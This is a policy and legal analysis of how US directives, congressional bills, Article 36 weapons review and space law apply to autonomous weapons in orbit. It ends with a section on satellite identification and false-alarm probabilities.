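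The timing of the reviews also suits aircraft better than spacecraft. For the largest programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start engineering a weapon for production. For others, it begins after a preliminary design review. Research and early prototypes come before that, so they need no senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use rather than for tests or experiments. Launch triggers neither review, so a programme could put an armed prototype in orbit as an experiment and seek fielding approval later. Officials could still refuse, but engineers could not bring the satellite back to the factory.

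In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver provision covers only the senior review, not the separate duties to test the weapon and examine its legality. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, describe the weapon, and give the reason and expected duration. This requirement also applies under any successor directive. It gives Congress no chance to object before a waiver is granted, and it does not cover weapons that a programme has classed as exempt.

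### Three hypothetical weapons

The exemptions were clearly not written primarily for satellites, so applying them to orbit takes some interpretation. The analysis that follows is unofficial.

The first example is an autonomous jammer, on a truck or a satellite, that jams any signal of a certain type it detects. It probably qualifies for the non-lethal exemption, provided that it also complies with Directive 3000.03E, because it acts on equipment without physical impact and kills nobody directly. Unlike the two exemptions for defence, this one does not require an operator who can intervene. A jammer could therefore choose satellites by itself, with no operator able to stop it, and still not need approval from senior officials.

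The exemption seems reasonable for a device that interrupts a radar satellite for ten minutes, but much less so for one that might jam a missile-warning satellite by mistake, because the government that lost its warning could fear a nuclear attack. It applies based on the kind of force used, regardless of what the target does. Its wording also doesn't distinguish reversible effects from permanent ones, so a laser that burns out a satellite's camera might qualify too, depending on how officials apply the policy on non-lethal weapons. Because US Space Command has handed ground-based jamming to other commands, jammers have the most users but may get the least scrutiny from senior officials.

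Suppose an escort satellite guards a missile-warning satellite in geostationary orbit and fires a projectile at any spacecraft on a collision course. The force is kinetic, so the non-lethal exemption does not apply. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles might apply if a satellite counts as a vehicle.

There is a decent case that the exemption for defending remotely piloted "vehicles and/or vessels" covers satellites. Engineers routinely call satellites "space vehicles", and the directive's glossary includes space platforms among those that an operator can control remotely. However, the exemption for crewed sites uses the broader word "platforms", and lawyers often treat a change of word as a change of meaning. "Remotely piloted" also describes a drone better than a satellite that coasts for weeks between commands. The wording slightly favours including satellites, but the purpose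 of the exemption weighs against it, because a mistaken shot in defence of a drone may destroy one piece of equipment, while a mistaken shot in geostationary orbit leaves fragments that stay there. A programme in doubt should ask the working group or go through the review.

The supervision requirement is a firmer obstacle. Under the directive, an operator must be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon system fails, and the definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. An escort that keeps firing after an enemy jams its link is therefore not operator-supervised and loses the exemption, even though its designers would most want it to act when the link is lost. An escort that holds fire when the link drops could keep the exemption, but it would still need to give the operator enough time to intervene, and the operator may have only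 seconds if the attacker starts close by.

The semi-autonomous exemption is an easier way around the review. An officer could load the catalogue numbers of fifty foreign satellites into the escort, which would fire on any of them that came within ten kilometres. Under the directive, an operator may select individual targets or a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, but not a whole class of target. Fifty named satellites are not a class, and the directive sets no time limit between selection and attack, so the escort would formally be semi-autonomous even though software would decide whether and when to fire. Such lists are more practical in space than on land, because trackers have catalogued most large objects in orbit, while an army can rarely name every enemy tank in advance. A strict reviewer could reply that the officer only listed possible targets, since the directive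 defines target selection as selecting targets "for engagement". The update could resolve this by tying each selection to a particular engagement.

A space-based interceptor has the weakest claim to any exemption. It destroys missiles by impact, and it protects cities, not uncrewed vehicles. The exemption for crewed sites comes closest to applying, because a missile attack is time-critical and the weapon does not have to be located at the installation it defends. But that exemption covers local, static defence of installations, which fits a gun battery at an air base far better than a missile defence system covering a continent. If the interceptor chooses its own targets, it should go to senior review.

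An interceptor system should go through policy review even if it chooses its own targets only in wartime. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover a weapon with an autonomous mode, however rarely commanders intend to use that mode. Gen. Guetlein plans to keep Golden Dome under full human control in peacetime and to automate more as a threat accelerates. That plan would need the review if the automated mode included choosing targets. Operators might still be able to supervise the system when the first shot comes too early for a human decision. The interceptor may fly for up to two minutes, and an operator with a working link might use some of that time to call it off. Aborting would still waste the interceptor, and another government might see the shot before it learned of the abort.

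The suggested date for an operational capability, 2028, falls before the final test against a missile in flight. Providing that capability counts as fielding, even if it consists of prototypes, so the three officials might have to decide whether to approve the weapon without that test, unless the deputy secretary waives their review.

### The record of the review

In 2019 the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Later it said only in general terms that the process was in use. In DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, Brandi Vincent describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons. Secretary Meink would not even say whether the Space Force had tested the orbital weapons he announced in September 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether senior officials reviewed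 them.

The 2019 statement has several possible explanations. The services may not have been building weapons that chose their own targets, or the exemptions may have covered the ones they were building. Programmes may have kept a human in the design to avoid an unfamiliar process, in which case the review requirement influenced weapons even though no review took place. Scharre's complaint about the 2012 text suggests another possibility, that nobody knew how to start a review. Without a list of the weapons that officials approved, refused or exempted, there is no way to tell which explanation is correct or whether the review catches bad designs.

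The evidence about the staff work that a review relies on is slightly better. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The division that helps teach those tenets had filled three of its ten approved posts.

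Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the directive requires monitoring to be in place before officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, and it requires consistency with the department's AI principles. If the project teams' answers are typical, the under secretaries may be approving weapons on the basis of safeguards that the teams cannot describe.

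### The dispute over the update

The administration's case for change is mostly about speed. In the June memorandum, Trump blamed his predecessors for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and said that competitors were deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He called for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April, the Pentagon also anticipates a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

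Troops without a working defence can die while officials study one. But the memorandum does not identify the senior review as a barrier, and there is little public evidence that it has been one. No weapon had needed the review by 2019, so it cannot have delayed many approvals by then. It may have discouraged engineers from proposing autonomous weapons, which supporters of the review would consider a benefit and critics a loss.

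Parts of the memorandum could also support a stricter directive. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A satellite that keeps attacking while out of contact would be unlikely to meet that definition. The White House also ordered the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, a month after the directive's deadline.

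A separate order, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 28 September to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons, may better show what the Pentagon means by removing barriers. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, that services may not repeat a safety review without a material change that creates new risk, and that officials must sign an explanation for every refusal. Requiring reasons for refusals but not for approvals makes it easier to approve a weapon. The order does not cover spacecraft, and the same approach would be riskier in orbit, where mistakes are harder to undo and reviewers have few earlier cases to rely on.

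Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected a week after the memorandum. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) doubted that anyone had analysed the risks well enough to rewrite the directive in 90 days. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by restricting American bases and overflight. He also argued that an enemy could cause such an incident on purpose by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. This argument applies directly to an escort satellite, because an adversary who learned what made it fire could trick it into destroying a third country's spacecraft. The argument about allies applies less well, because satellites do not need overflight rights, so an ally has less leverage over a weapon in orbit than over one on its soil.

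Contractors had been another possible check. The Pentagon now wants its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, it took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which the armed forces depend. This requirement is militarily sound, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon in wartime, but it also makes the Pentagon's own review more important.

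Others want the update to change what counts as a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and recommends treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a separate weapon system. For Golden Dome, this could determine what officials review. Software on the ground might select the target missile while the interceptor only flies to it. If different offices bought the software and the interceptor, each could say that the other had the autonomous weapon.

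### Bills in Congress

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, want to put a version of the review into law. Their bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), would require approval before prototyping, which would close the gap for armed experiments in orbit. Approval would last three years, so a satellite with a long service life would need several reviews. If it failed one, the only remedies would be new software or a command to shut the weapon down.

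The bill would treat the three hypothetical weapons differently from the directive. It has no exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force, so the jammer would generally need a review. The escort and the interceptor might both avoid review if an operator could stop them in time, because the bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks on any target, not just on crewed sites. For the escort, it would no longer matter whether a satellite counts as a vehicle. The senators may not have intended to require review of a jammer while exempting two weapons that destroy their targets. The interceptor would still need the Pentagon's own review unless the department changed the directive to match the bill.

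The bill would also reduce the number of reviewers. The under secretary for research and engineering would decide alone before prototyping and consult the vice chairman before fielding. The policy chief, the current signatory best placed to judge how foreign governments might react, would lose the power to block a weapon. An unmonitored weapon could avoid the usual requirements if the secretary, after a review, found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. Any of the congressional defence committees could object within 30 days. This would let Congress object before the weapon is used, which the present waiver rules do not.

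The annual defence authorisation bill contains some related provisions. Senator Mark Kelly added one to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, but does not specify what human judgement must involve. A Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but what the full Senate and the House have done since is unverified. Committee approval does not make a provision law, so a reviewer should rely only on the final act.

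Incident reports would help with autonomous weapons in orbit, where the public has almost no record of how they behave. A rule about lethal force would help less, because satellites have no crews and destroying one may kill nobody, even if it starts a war.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star command to speed up the adoption of drones and other uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners expect to propose a commander to the president by 7 January and want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Each service will also create its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The command needs legislation, but the planners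 wrote in a 30 November memo that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The memo does not mention the senior review of weapons, and the signatories in the 2023 directive remain the same. Its description of the command's mission refers to "unmanned capabilities" but not satellites, so it is unclear whether the command would handle space weapons.

The new command could change who submits weapons for review. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", similar to those of US Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. The directive makes the leader of Special Operations Command responsible for testing weapons, arranging their legal review and submitting them to the under secretaries. Most combatant commanders are responsible only for how they use weapons. If the new command starts to develop its own weapons, the department should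 add its commander to the list of those who must submit them.

The command's approach to buying weapons may cause more trouble than its place in the hierarchy. Its planners wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions and exercises can take place before fielding, but combat cannot, because the directive treats operational use as fielding even for a prototype. The three officials would therefore have to approve a weapon before the planners had the combat results they want to judge it by.

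## Legal review under the laws of war and space law

Before the Pentagon can buy a weapon that avoids the senior review, a lawyer must still assess whether it could be used lawfully. Most states must conduct these legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

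### Who must review, and what counts as a weapon

The Protocol binds China, Russia and most European states, but not the United States, which signed but never ratified it, or India and Israel, which did neither. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law still gives these states a duty to review weapons. Supporters argue that a state obliged to use its weapons lawfully must check them first. Critics reply that a state can obey the rules on use without any advance review, and that few states have shown that they feel bound to conduct one. Mahanic (2021), in *To Serve Man*, a McGill University thesis on reviewing space weapons, leaves the question open. He cites an estimate that 15 to 20 states have a review process, and lists China and Russia among the parties that have not indicated whether they comply.

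The United States reviews weapons under its own policy, which in 2021 required an authorised Defense Department lawyer to examine every intended weapon purchase. The US government has never said definitively whether it considers these reviews a legal duty or just good practice, so a future administration could narrow them without breaking a treaty.

The Air Force's definition of a weapon, which the Space Force was still using in 2021, includes devices that "temporarily incapacitate" property. That seems to cover a jammer, though an earlier version excluded electronic warfare. Mahanic prefers to reserve "weapon" for things meant to kill or physically destroy, but thinks jammers still need review as means or methods of warfare. Jammers are the weapons least likely to go through the senior review, so the lawyers may be the only people outside the programme who examine them.

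"Means of warfare" can also include software. Mahanic cites the legal writer Justin McClelland, who argues that an electronic system that analyses data and supplies a target needs review. On that view, buying Golden Dome's targeting software separately from its interceptors would not exempt the software from review.

### Bans and indiscriminate weapons

Article 36 does not prescribe a method of review. American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause needless injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule prohibits it. Australia and the Red Cross also consider damage to the natural environment and the "dictates of public conscience". The rule on needless injury protects combatants, so it hardly matters for weapons aimed at uncrewed satellites.

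Few treaties ban weapons that armed forces are likely to put in orbit. Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but allows conventional weapons. The 1963 Partial Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in space. A protocol on blinding lasers protects people's eyes but not satellite cameras. The legal scholar David Koplow has suggested that debris from anti-satellite weapons could unlawfully interfere with the satellites that verify arms control treaties. Mahanic found no state that had raised this objection.

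A weapon is indiscriminate if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Mahanic thinks most anti-satellite weapons easily pass the first part of this test, because hitting an object moving at eight kilometres a second takes great accuracy. This is a good argument about aim, but it does not cover identification, since an escort satellite could steer accurately into the wrong spacecraft.

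The standard is also lenient. Under the US law of war manual, a weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if no one could use it lawfully. The manual's example is a Second World War plan for bombs carried by bats. Under New Zealand's manual, even a largely unguided rocket could be lawful in the rare case where an area contains only military objectives. An escort with unreliable recognition software would probably pass by that standard, since a commander could send it somewhere with no civilian satellites nearby. The most useful result of a review may therefore be the conditions attached to approval, such as where the escort may patrol and what it may attack.

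A jammer that blocks every satellite navigation receiver in an area is harder to defend legally, because it affects airliners as well as enemy aircraft. Mahanic cites writers who doubt that anyone can use one lawfully in a city, though he considers the point uncertain. Jamming the signal sent up to one satellite is much more selective.

### Debris and calling off an attack

Debris is the main reason to doubt that an attacker can limit the effects of a destructive weapon in orbit. Mahanic thinks a weapon that scatters pellets across a satellite's path is probably unlawful, but does not apply the same reasoning to a precise interceptor, even though its collision also creates fragments. The distinction makes some sense, because the first weapon works by spreading debris and the second produces it as a by-product, but fragments from either can hit another satellite years later and do its owner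 the same harm.

The law of war deals with the by-products of an attack, such as debris, mainly through proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders normally make that judgement for each attack, but a reviewer can set limits beforehand. One example is a maximum altitude for collisions, so that most fragments fall back into the atmosphere within a few years. No such limit would work in geostationary orbit, so a reviewer could reasonably approve only weapons that leave the target in one piece.

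The Protocol also has a rule against widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, thinks this rule binds only the Protocol's parties. On his view, an American reviewer could leave out a question about debris that an Australian reviewer would have to consider.

Article 57 of the Protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This is difficult for an autonomous weapon, because it can detect only the changes it is designed to check for. If an escort identifies its target once and then stops processing new data, it cannot react when the supposed attacker turns away. A reviewer should ask what information could stop an attack, whether it would reach the weapon or an operator in time, and when stopping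 becomes physically impossible.

*Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), by a study group at the International Institute of Space Law (IISL), recommends that a human oversee every use of an AI-driven satellite for targeting. This proposal may go further than existing law, which requires people to take precautions but might let them do so by restricting the weapon before they activate it. Boothby suggests asking whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the targeting rules in actual operations, which is a harder test than asking whether anyone could ever use it lawfully.

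### Space law and liability

Ricci Bitti (2025), in *From the Legal Vacuum to Autonomous ASAT (Anti-Satellite Weapons)*, argues that the lack of binding norms has encouraged states to develop such weapons. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega make the narrower point that no binding rule explicitly covers the use of AI in space. Their claim is more accurate, because Article III of the Outer Space Treaty applies general international law, including the UN Charter, to space. That law still applies when a state's software destroys a foreign satellite.

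Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. The responsible state is obvious for an armed force's own satellite, but less so if a contractor in one country operates the satellite, a company in a second maintains its AI, and the servers are in a third. IISL's group disagreed about such cases. One member thought the software developer's state could be responsible, since it might be the only one able to supervise updates. Others preferred the state that deploys and controls the spacecraft, which seems more practical because the operator knows the mission and can switch the weapon off.

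Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with due regard for one another's interests in space. A state must also consult others before an activity that it has reason to believe would cause potentially harmful interference with their activities. States plan patrols and weapon tests months ahead, which leaves time to consult before deployment, though not in the seconds before a shot. A reviewer should therefore check whether the deployment itself requires consultation. Because the treaty does not define harmful interference, a government has wide discretion to decide that consultation is not required.

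Article VII makes launching states liable for damage their space objects cause, and the 1972 Liability Convention gives the details. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility. A satellite can have several launching states, and the victim may claim full compensation from any of them. If the United States launched an armed escort from New Zealand, New Zealand would also be liable for damage the escort caused. Allies that host launches therefore have a financial reason to ask what the legal review found.

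A launching state remains liable for a satellite after it is sold in orbit. If a government bought an inspection satellite in orbit and turned it into a weapon with new software, the state that launched it could still face a claim for damage the satellite caused. IISL recommends that liability pass to the new operator, who controls the mission, but for now the parties would have to arrange that by contract.

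The Convention's standard of liability depends on where the damage occurs. Liability is absolute for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, so the claimant must show only that the space object caused the damage. In orbit, the claimant must also prove fault. Both standards could apply to a single mistake by a boost-phase defence. If it fired several interceptors at a civil rocket, liability would be absolute for damage caused by any that missed and fell on a town. To claim for the rocket, the launching state would have to prove that the attacker was at fault.

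### A commercial satellite disabled by mistake

Suppose an American escort is guarding a missile-warning satellite in geostationary orbit when a thruster fault sends a communications satellite drifting towards it. The communications satellite belongs to a company in a neutral country and carries telephone calls and airline messages, along with some traffic for a foreign army. The escort's software misclassifies the drift as an attack, and the escort destroys the communications satellite's electronics with a burst of microwaves.

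IISL's group uses a similar case, in which an AI-controlled satellite mistakes a civilian craft's manoeuvres for hostile ones, to argue for stringent review. It mistakenly places the review duty in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a separate treaty, and offers general principles instead of a checklist. For this escort, the reviewer should have demanded:

- measured rates at which the software mistakes faulty, drifting or manoeuvring satellites for attackers
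- a current list of nearby satellites that carry civilian traffic, and the name of the office that updates it
- an estimate of what civilians would lose if each of those satellites failed
- evidence that the escort would warn an operator, or move the guarded satellite, before using force
- a demonstration that an operator can stop the attack, and that the escort holds fire if the link fails

In peacetime, the neutral country could bring a claim against the United States as a launching state, but would have to prove fault. AI makes fault harder to prove because nobody ordered the particular shot, so the fault might lie in the programming, the testing or the decision to deploy. Some members of IISL's group thought existing product liability rules could treat the error like any other software fault, while others doubted that this would work for systems that learn.

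Either way, the legal review would be important evidence. If it showed that the reviewer knew about frequent errors and approved the escort anyway, the claimant would have a strong case. A careful review with sound test data would help the United States argue that it had taken reasonable care. The review and the test data would probably be secret, and the claimant has no general right to see them.

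If the escort had only jammed the satellite, compensation would be less likely. The Convention covers death, injury and loss of or damage to property, and lost revenue from an interrupted service fits that definition poorly. A jammer on a truck is not a space object, so the Convention would not apply to it. The neutral country could still complain that the United States had broken other rules of international law, but it could not use the Convention's claims procedure.

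### How armed conflict changes the answer

The law of war applies when an armed conflict exists, even if no one has declared it. IISL's group says lawyers still debate what counts as an armed conflict in space, so it is unclear whether a single mistaken shot would start one. Suppose instead that the United States is already at war with the country whose army uses the commercial satellite.

The satellite might then be a lawful target. An object becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if attacking it offers a definite military advantage. The United States has used commercial satellites heavily in war, including in Iraq in 2003. As Mahanic explains, the law has no intermediate category for "dual-use" objects. Once the satellite qualifies as a military objective, its civilian traffic counts only in the proportionality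 assessment.

IISL's group recommends international rules that would prohibit attacks on civilian assets "even when they serve auxiliary military purposes". Such rules would protect many satellites that states are now allowed to attack. They would also let an army protect its communications by using satellites that serve civilian customers, so armed forces are likely to resist them. According to the group, Russia has already said that it considers dual-use satellites legitimate targets.

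The escort fired because it misread a drift, and nobody weighed the loss to airlines and telephone users against the military gain. The attack could therefore have violated the duty to take precautions even if the satellite was a lawful target. If the military traffic had belonged to a neutral army, the satellite would probably have been a civilian object. Attacking it by honest mistake would not automatically be a violation, but the United States would have to show that it had done what was feasible to avoid the mistake.

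Compensation also works differently in wartime. The Liability Convention has no exception for war, but how far it applies between enemies is unsettled. A neutral owner has the better argument that the Convention still protects it. Under the law of war, a state owes compensation for violations, so civilians harmed by a lawful attack usually have no claim. A wartime dispute might therefore be about whether the attack was lawful, rather than whether the escort's makers or operators were careless, as it would be in peacetime.

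Very little state practice exists to settle these questions. Ricci Bitti notes that no state is known to have used an anti-satellite weapon against another state's satellite, so no government has had to justify such an attack or pay compensation for one.

### Evidence, updates and secrecy

Legal review is most useful early, before a programme has spent money on a weapon it cannot lawfully use, but that is also when lawyers have the least evidence. They can read the design of a system meant to distinguish an attacking spacecraft from one drifting nearby, but only tests can show how often it succeeds. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this by requiring a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

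The preliminary review would be more useful if it stated what the tests must show. A lawyer could approve development on condition that the error rate stays below a set limit for each type of satellite nearby. The second reviewer would then compare the test results with those limits. Without such conditions, that reviewer may feel pressure to accept whatever performance the engineers achieved, because by then the weapon exists and may be in orbit.

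A later software update may make the approval out of date. Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and states and writers have different tests for when a change makes an old weapon new. Mahanic compares several of these tests. The last column below shows how each one applies to an escort whose engineers retrain its recognition software without changing its hardware or mission.

| Source of the test | What requires a new review | Would retraining count? |
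| --- | --- | --- |
| US Air Force, for cyber tools | More than a minor modification; routine software changes are minor if the intended effects stay the same | Possibly not, because the escort would still be meant to stop attackers |
| United Kingdom | A change in the weapon's use or capability | Probably, if it recognises different objects |
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to cyber warfare | A significant change that affects its operation | Only if its behaviour changes noticeably |
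| Boothby | A change in the relevant law, or an upgrade that alters combat performance | Yes, if its error rate changes |

Mahanic concludes that most of these tests depend on a weapon's intent and effects. That works for a missile with a new warhead, but intent is a poor guide for learned software because retraining can change how an escort behaves without changing its purpose. Boothby's test is better here because it relies on performance, which engineers can measure. They could run each new version against a fixed set of recorded approaches and send it back to the lawyers if any result worsened by more than an agreed amount. Fully reviewing every update would take too long when a security fix is urgent.

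A state that buys a weapon abroad has to carry out its own review, since it may have accepted different treaties from the exporting state. It should also review the seller's updates. Otherwise a foreign company could change what the weapon attacks after the buyer's lawyers have approved it.

States generally keep their legal reviews of weapons secret, although Australia has published its method. Mahanic points out that this secrecy also hides successes, such as weapons that lawyers stopped at the design stage. Secrecy about technical details is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a known error rate. A state could still publish how many weapons it reviewed, refused or approved with conditions, and say whether the reviewers had test data.

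### How far a review can restrain a weapon

Mahanic, who thanks colleagues in the US Air Force for their guidance, expects legal reviews to prohibit few space weapons. He thinks the reviews are valuable because lawyers can identify limits early and commanders can then build them into doctrine. For example, a state might decide to ram satellites only as a last resort, only in certain low orbits, or only on the order of a senior general or civilian leader. He compares this with nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945 even though no general ban stopped states from building them. The comparison is weak evidence for reviews, because the first nuclear powers built their weapons before Article 36 existed, and fear of retaliation is at least as good an explanation for why states haven't used them since.

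IISL's group wants firmer limits and suggests that a ban could cover autonomous attacks that halt critical satellite services, or that destroy spacecraft and create dangerous debris. The institute has not formally adopted this position. The Woomera Manual, a 2024 guide to the law of military space operations, is meant to state the law that already applies in peace, crisis and war. A reviewer should therefore consult the manual for existing rules and the IISL group's work for possible new ones.

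Mahanic's approach is the most realistic for weapons that people fire, because it needs no new treaty, but it works less well for autonomous weapons. Requiring a general to approve an attack is a safeguard only if the weapon cannot fire without that approval. Once a commander activates an escort that chooses its own targets, the only legal limits still in effect are those that engineers have built into it and those that an operator has time to enforce.

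## Setting the standard of identification

A limit such as "attack only a spacecraft that is attacking" works only if a person or software can tell which spacecraft is attacking. A standard of identification sets how certain the system or its operator must be before acting, and which evidence counts. No armed force appears to have published one for weapons in orbit. An engineer writing one should begin with how trackers identify an object, because each step can introduce errors.

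### From a detection to a named object

Most radars and telescopes observe a satellite for only a few minutes as it crosses their field of view. Software fits an orbit to the measured positions and compares it with a catalogue. If the catalogue predicts an object near that position at that time, the software gives the detection that object's catalogue number. Kyselica, Hrobár and colleagues (2025) report in *LCDC* that more than 27,000 artificial objects have regularly updated orbits.

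An unannounced engine burn can lead the software to attach the wrong number or find no match. A geomagnetic storm caused by the Sun can have the same effect on thousands of objects at once, because it heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which increases drag on everything in low orbit. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay et al., 2016) reports that the highest point of one satellite's orbit fell from 403 to 296 kilometres in four days during that storm. NORAD had trouble tracking satellites that week. An alarm that a satellite is out of place is therefore less informative just after a storm.

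Once an object has a number, analysts try to work out what it is. Its orbit shows what it can reach and gives a rough idea of its purpose, but unrelated objects can share an orbit, and anything a satellite releases starts out in almost the same orbit as the satellite.

A light curve, which plots brightness over time, adds information about size, surface and rotation. A regular flicker usually means that the object is spinning or tumbling. Measured brightness can be raised by a background star or reduced by thin cloud. Size estimates also depend on assumptions. Kyselica and colleagues calculated a diameter of 5.1 metres for an abandoned Atlas rocket stage by treating it as a sphere that reflects 17.5 percent of the light. If it reflected half as much, the same brightness would imply twice the area. The light curve of an inactive object can also change. The rotation period of a dead Delta 4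 stage fell from 273 seconds in December 2015 to about 180 in September 2023, probably because of pressure from sunlight. Software that treats a change of spin as a sign of activity could therefore raise a false alarm about debris.

The strength of a radar return depends on an object's shape, material and angle as well as its size, so a flat panel facing the radar can look bigger than a larger object seen edge-on. Some radars can build an image of an object as it turns. This works much better for objects in low orbit, because the return weakens with the fourth power of distance. A return from geostationary orbit is about 26 million times weaker than one from 500 kilometres.

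A photograph from a nearby satellite is the most direct evidence, but it shows only the outside. It can show a robotic arm, but not whether the arm is for refuelling satellites or breaking them. Taking the photograph also requires flying close to the other satellite, which may alarm its owner.

Radio emissions show that a satellite is working, and small flaws in its transmitter can act as a fingerprint. Failing to detect emissions is only weak evidence that the satellite isn't working, because it may be transmitting in another direction. A false transmitter can broadcast a real satellite's identity code.

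### Motion and purpose

All of this evidence concerns what an object is and how it moves. An inspector, a repair craft and an attacker must each match the target's orbit and close the distance, so their tracks can look alike for days. Differences appear late in the approach, when a craft that intends to dock slows to a few centimetres a second and usually pauses at set distances while its operators check it. An inspector stops short or flies around the target. An attacker that plans to ram has no reason to slow down, but one that plans to seize the target can fly exactly like a repair craft until it takes hold, and even better sensors would not tell the two apart before then.

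Evidence of purpose has to come from elsewhere. The target's owner knows whether it ordered a repair. The approaching spacecraft's operator may have announced the visit, or may respond if contacted. An attacker can falsely claim to be inspecting the target, but if the target's owner never arranged the approach, servicing can be ruled out.

Another option is to define a threat by conduct. An escort could treat any craft as hostile if, after a warning, it came within ten kilometres on a collision course. Sensors can measure its distance and course. But the rule would also cover a civil satellite with a stuck thruster and a failed radio, and whoever approves the rule should accept that in writing.

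### What an alarm proves

Even a good sensor can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one approach in 10,000 is hostile, and that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and falsely flags 1 percent of harmless approaches.

Out of a million approaches, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are harmless. The sensor detects 99 percent of the attacks, which gives 99 correct alarms, but it also raises 9,999 false ones. Only about 1 percent of alarms therefore mean an attack, and an operator responding to an alarm needs this figure rather than the detection rate.

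Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes further evidence easy to add:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if hostile ÷ chance of an alarm if harmless)

The odds before any alarm are 1 to 9,999. The fraction in brackets is 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99, so one alarm makes the odds 99 to 9,999. If the sensors err independently of one another, an alarm from a second sensor multiplies the odds by 99 again, and so does an alarm from a third.

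| Alarms | Attacks that set them off | Harmless approaches that set them off | Chance of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Two, independent | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Three, independent | 97 | 1 | 99.0% |
| Three, with a shared cause of error | 97 | 101 | 49.0% |

The last row assumes that something fools all three sensors together in one of every 10,000 harmless approaches. That adds 100 false triple alarms to the one expected by chance, and the probability of an attack drops from 99 percent to 49 percent. A fourth sensor with the same weakness would leave the probability at about 49 percent, but one unaffected by the shared cause would bring it back to 99 percent, even if its false-alarm rate were no better than the others'.

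A standard should require independent kinds of evidence, such as a radar track, an infrared detection and a radio intercept, rather than just a set number of sensors. The designer should also list what could fool several of them at once, including sunlight, a faulty catalogue, shared software and deliberate deception. Whether sensors count as independent also depends on the question. Three different sensors may correctly agree that a craft is closing in without showing why, since a legitimate repair visit could produce the same readings as an attack on all three.

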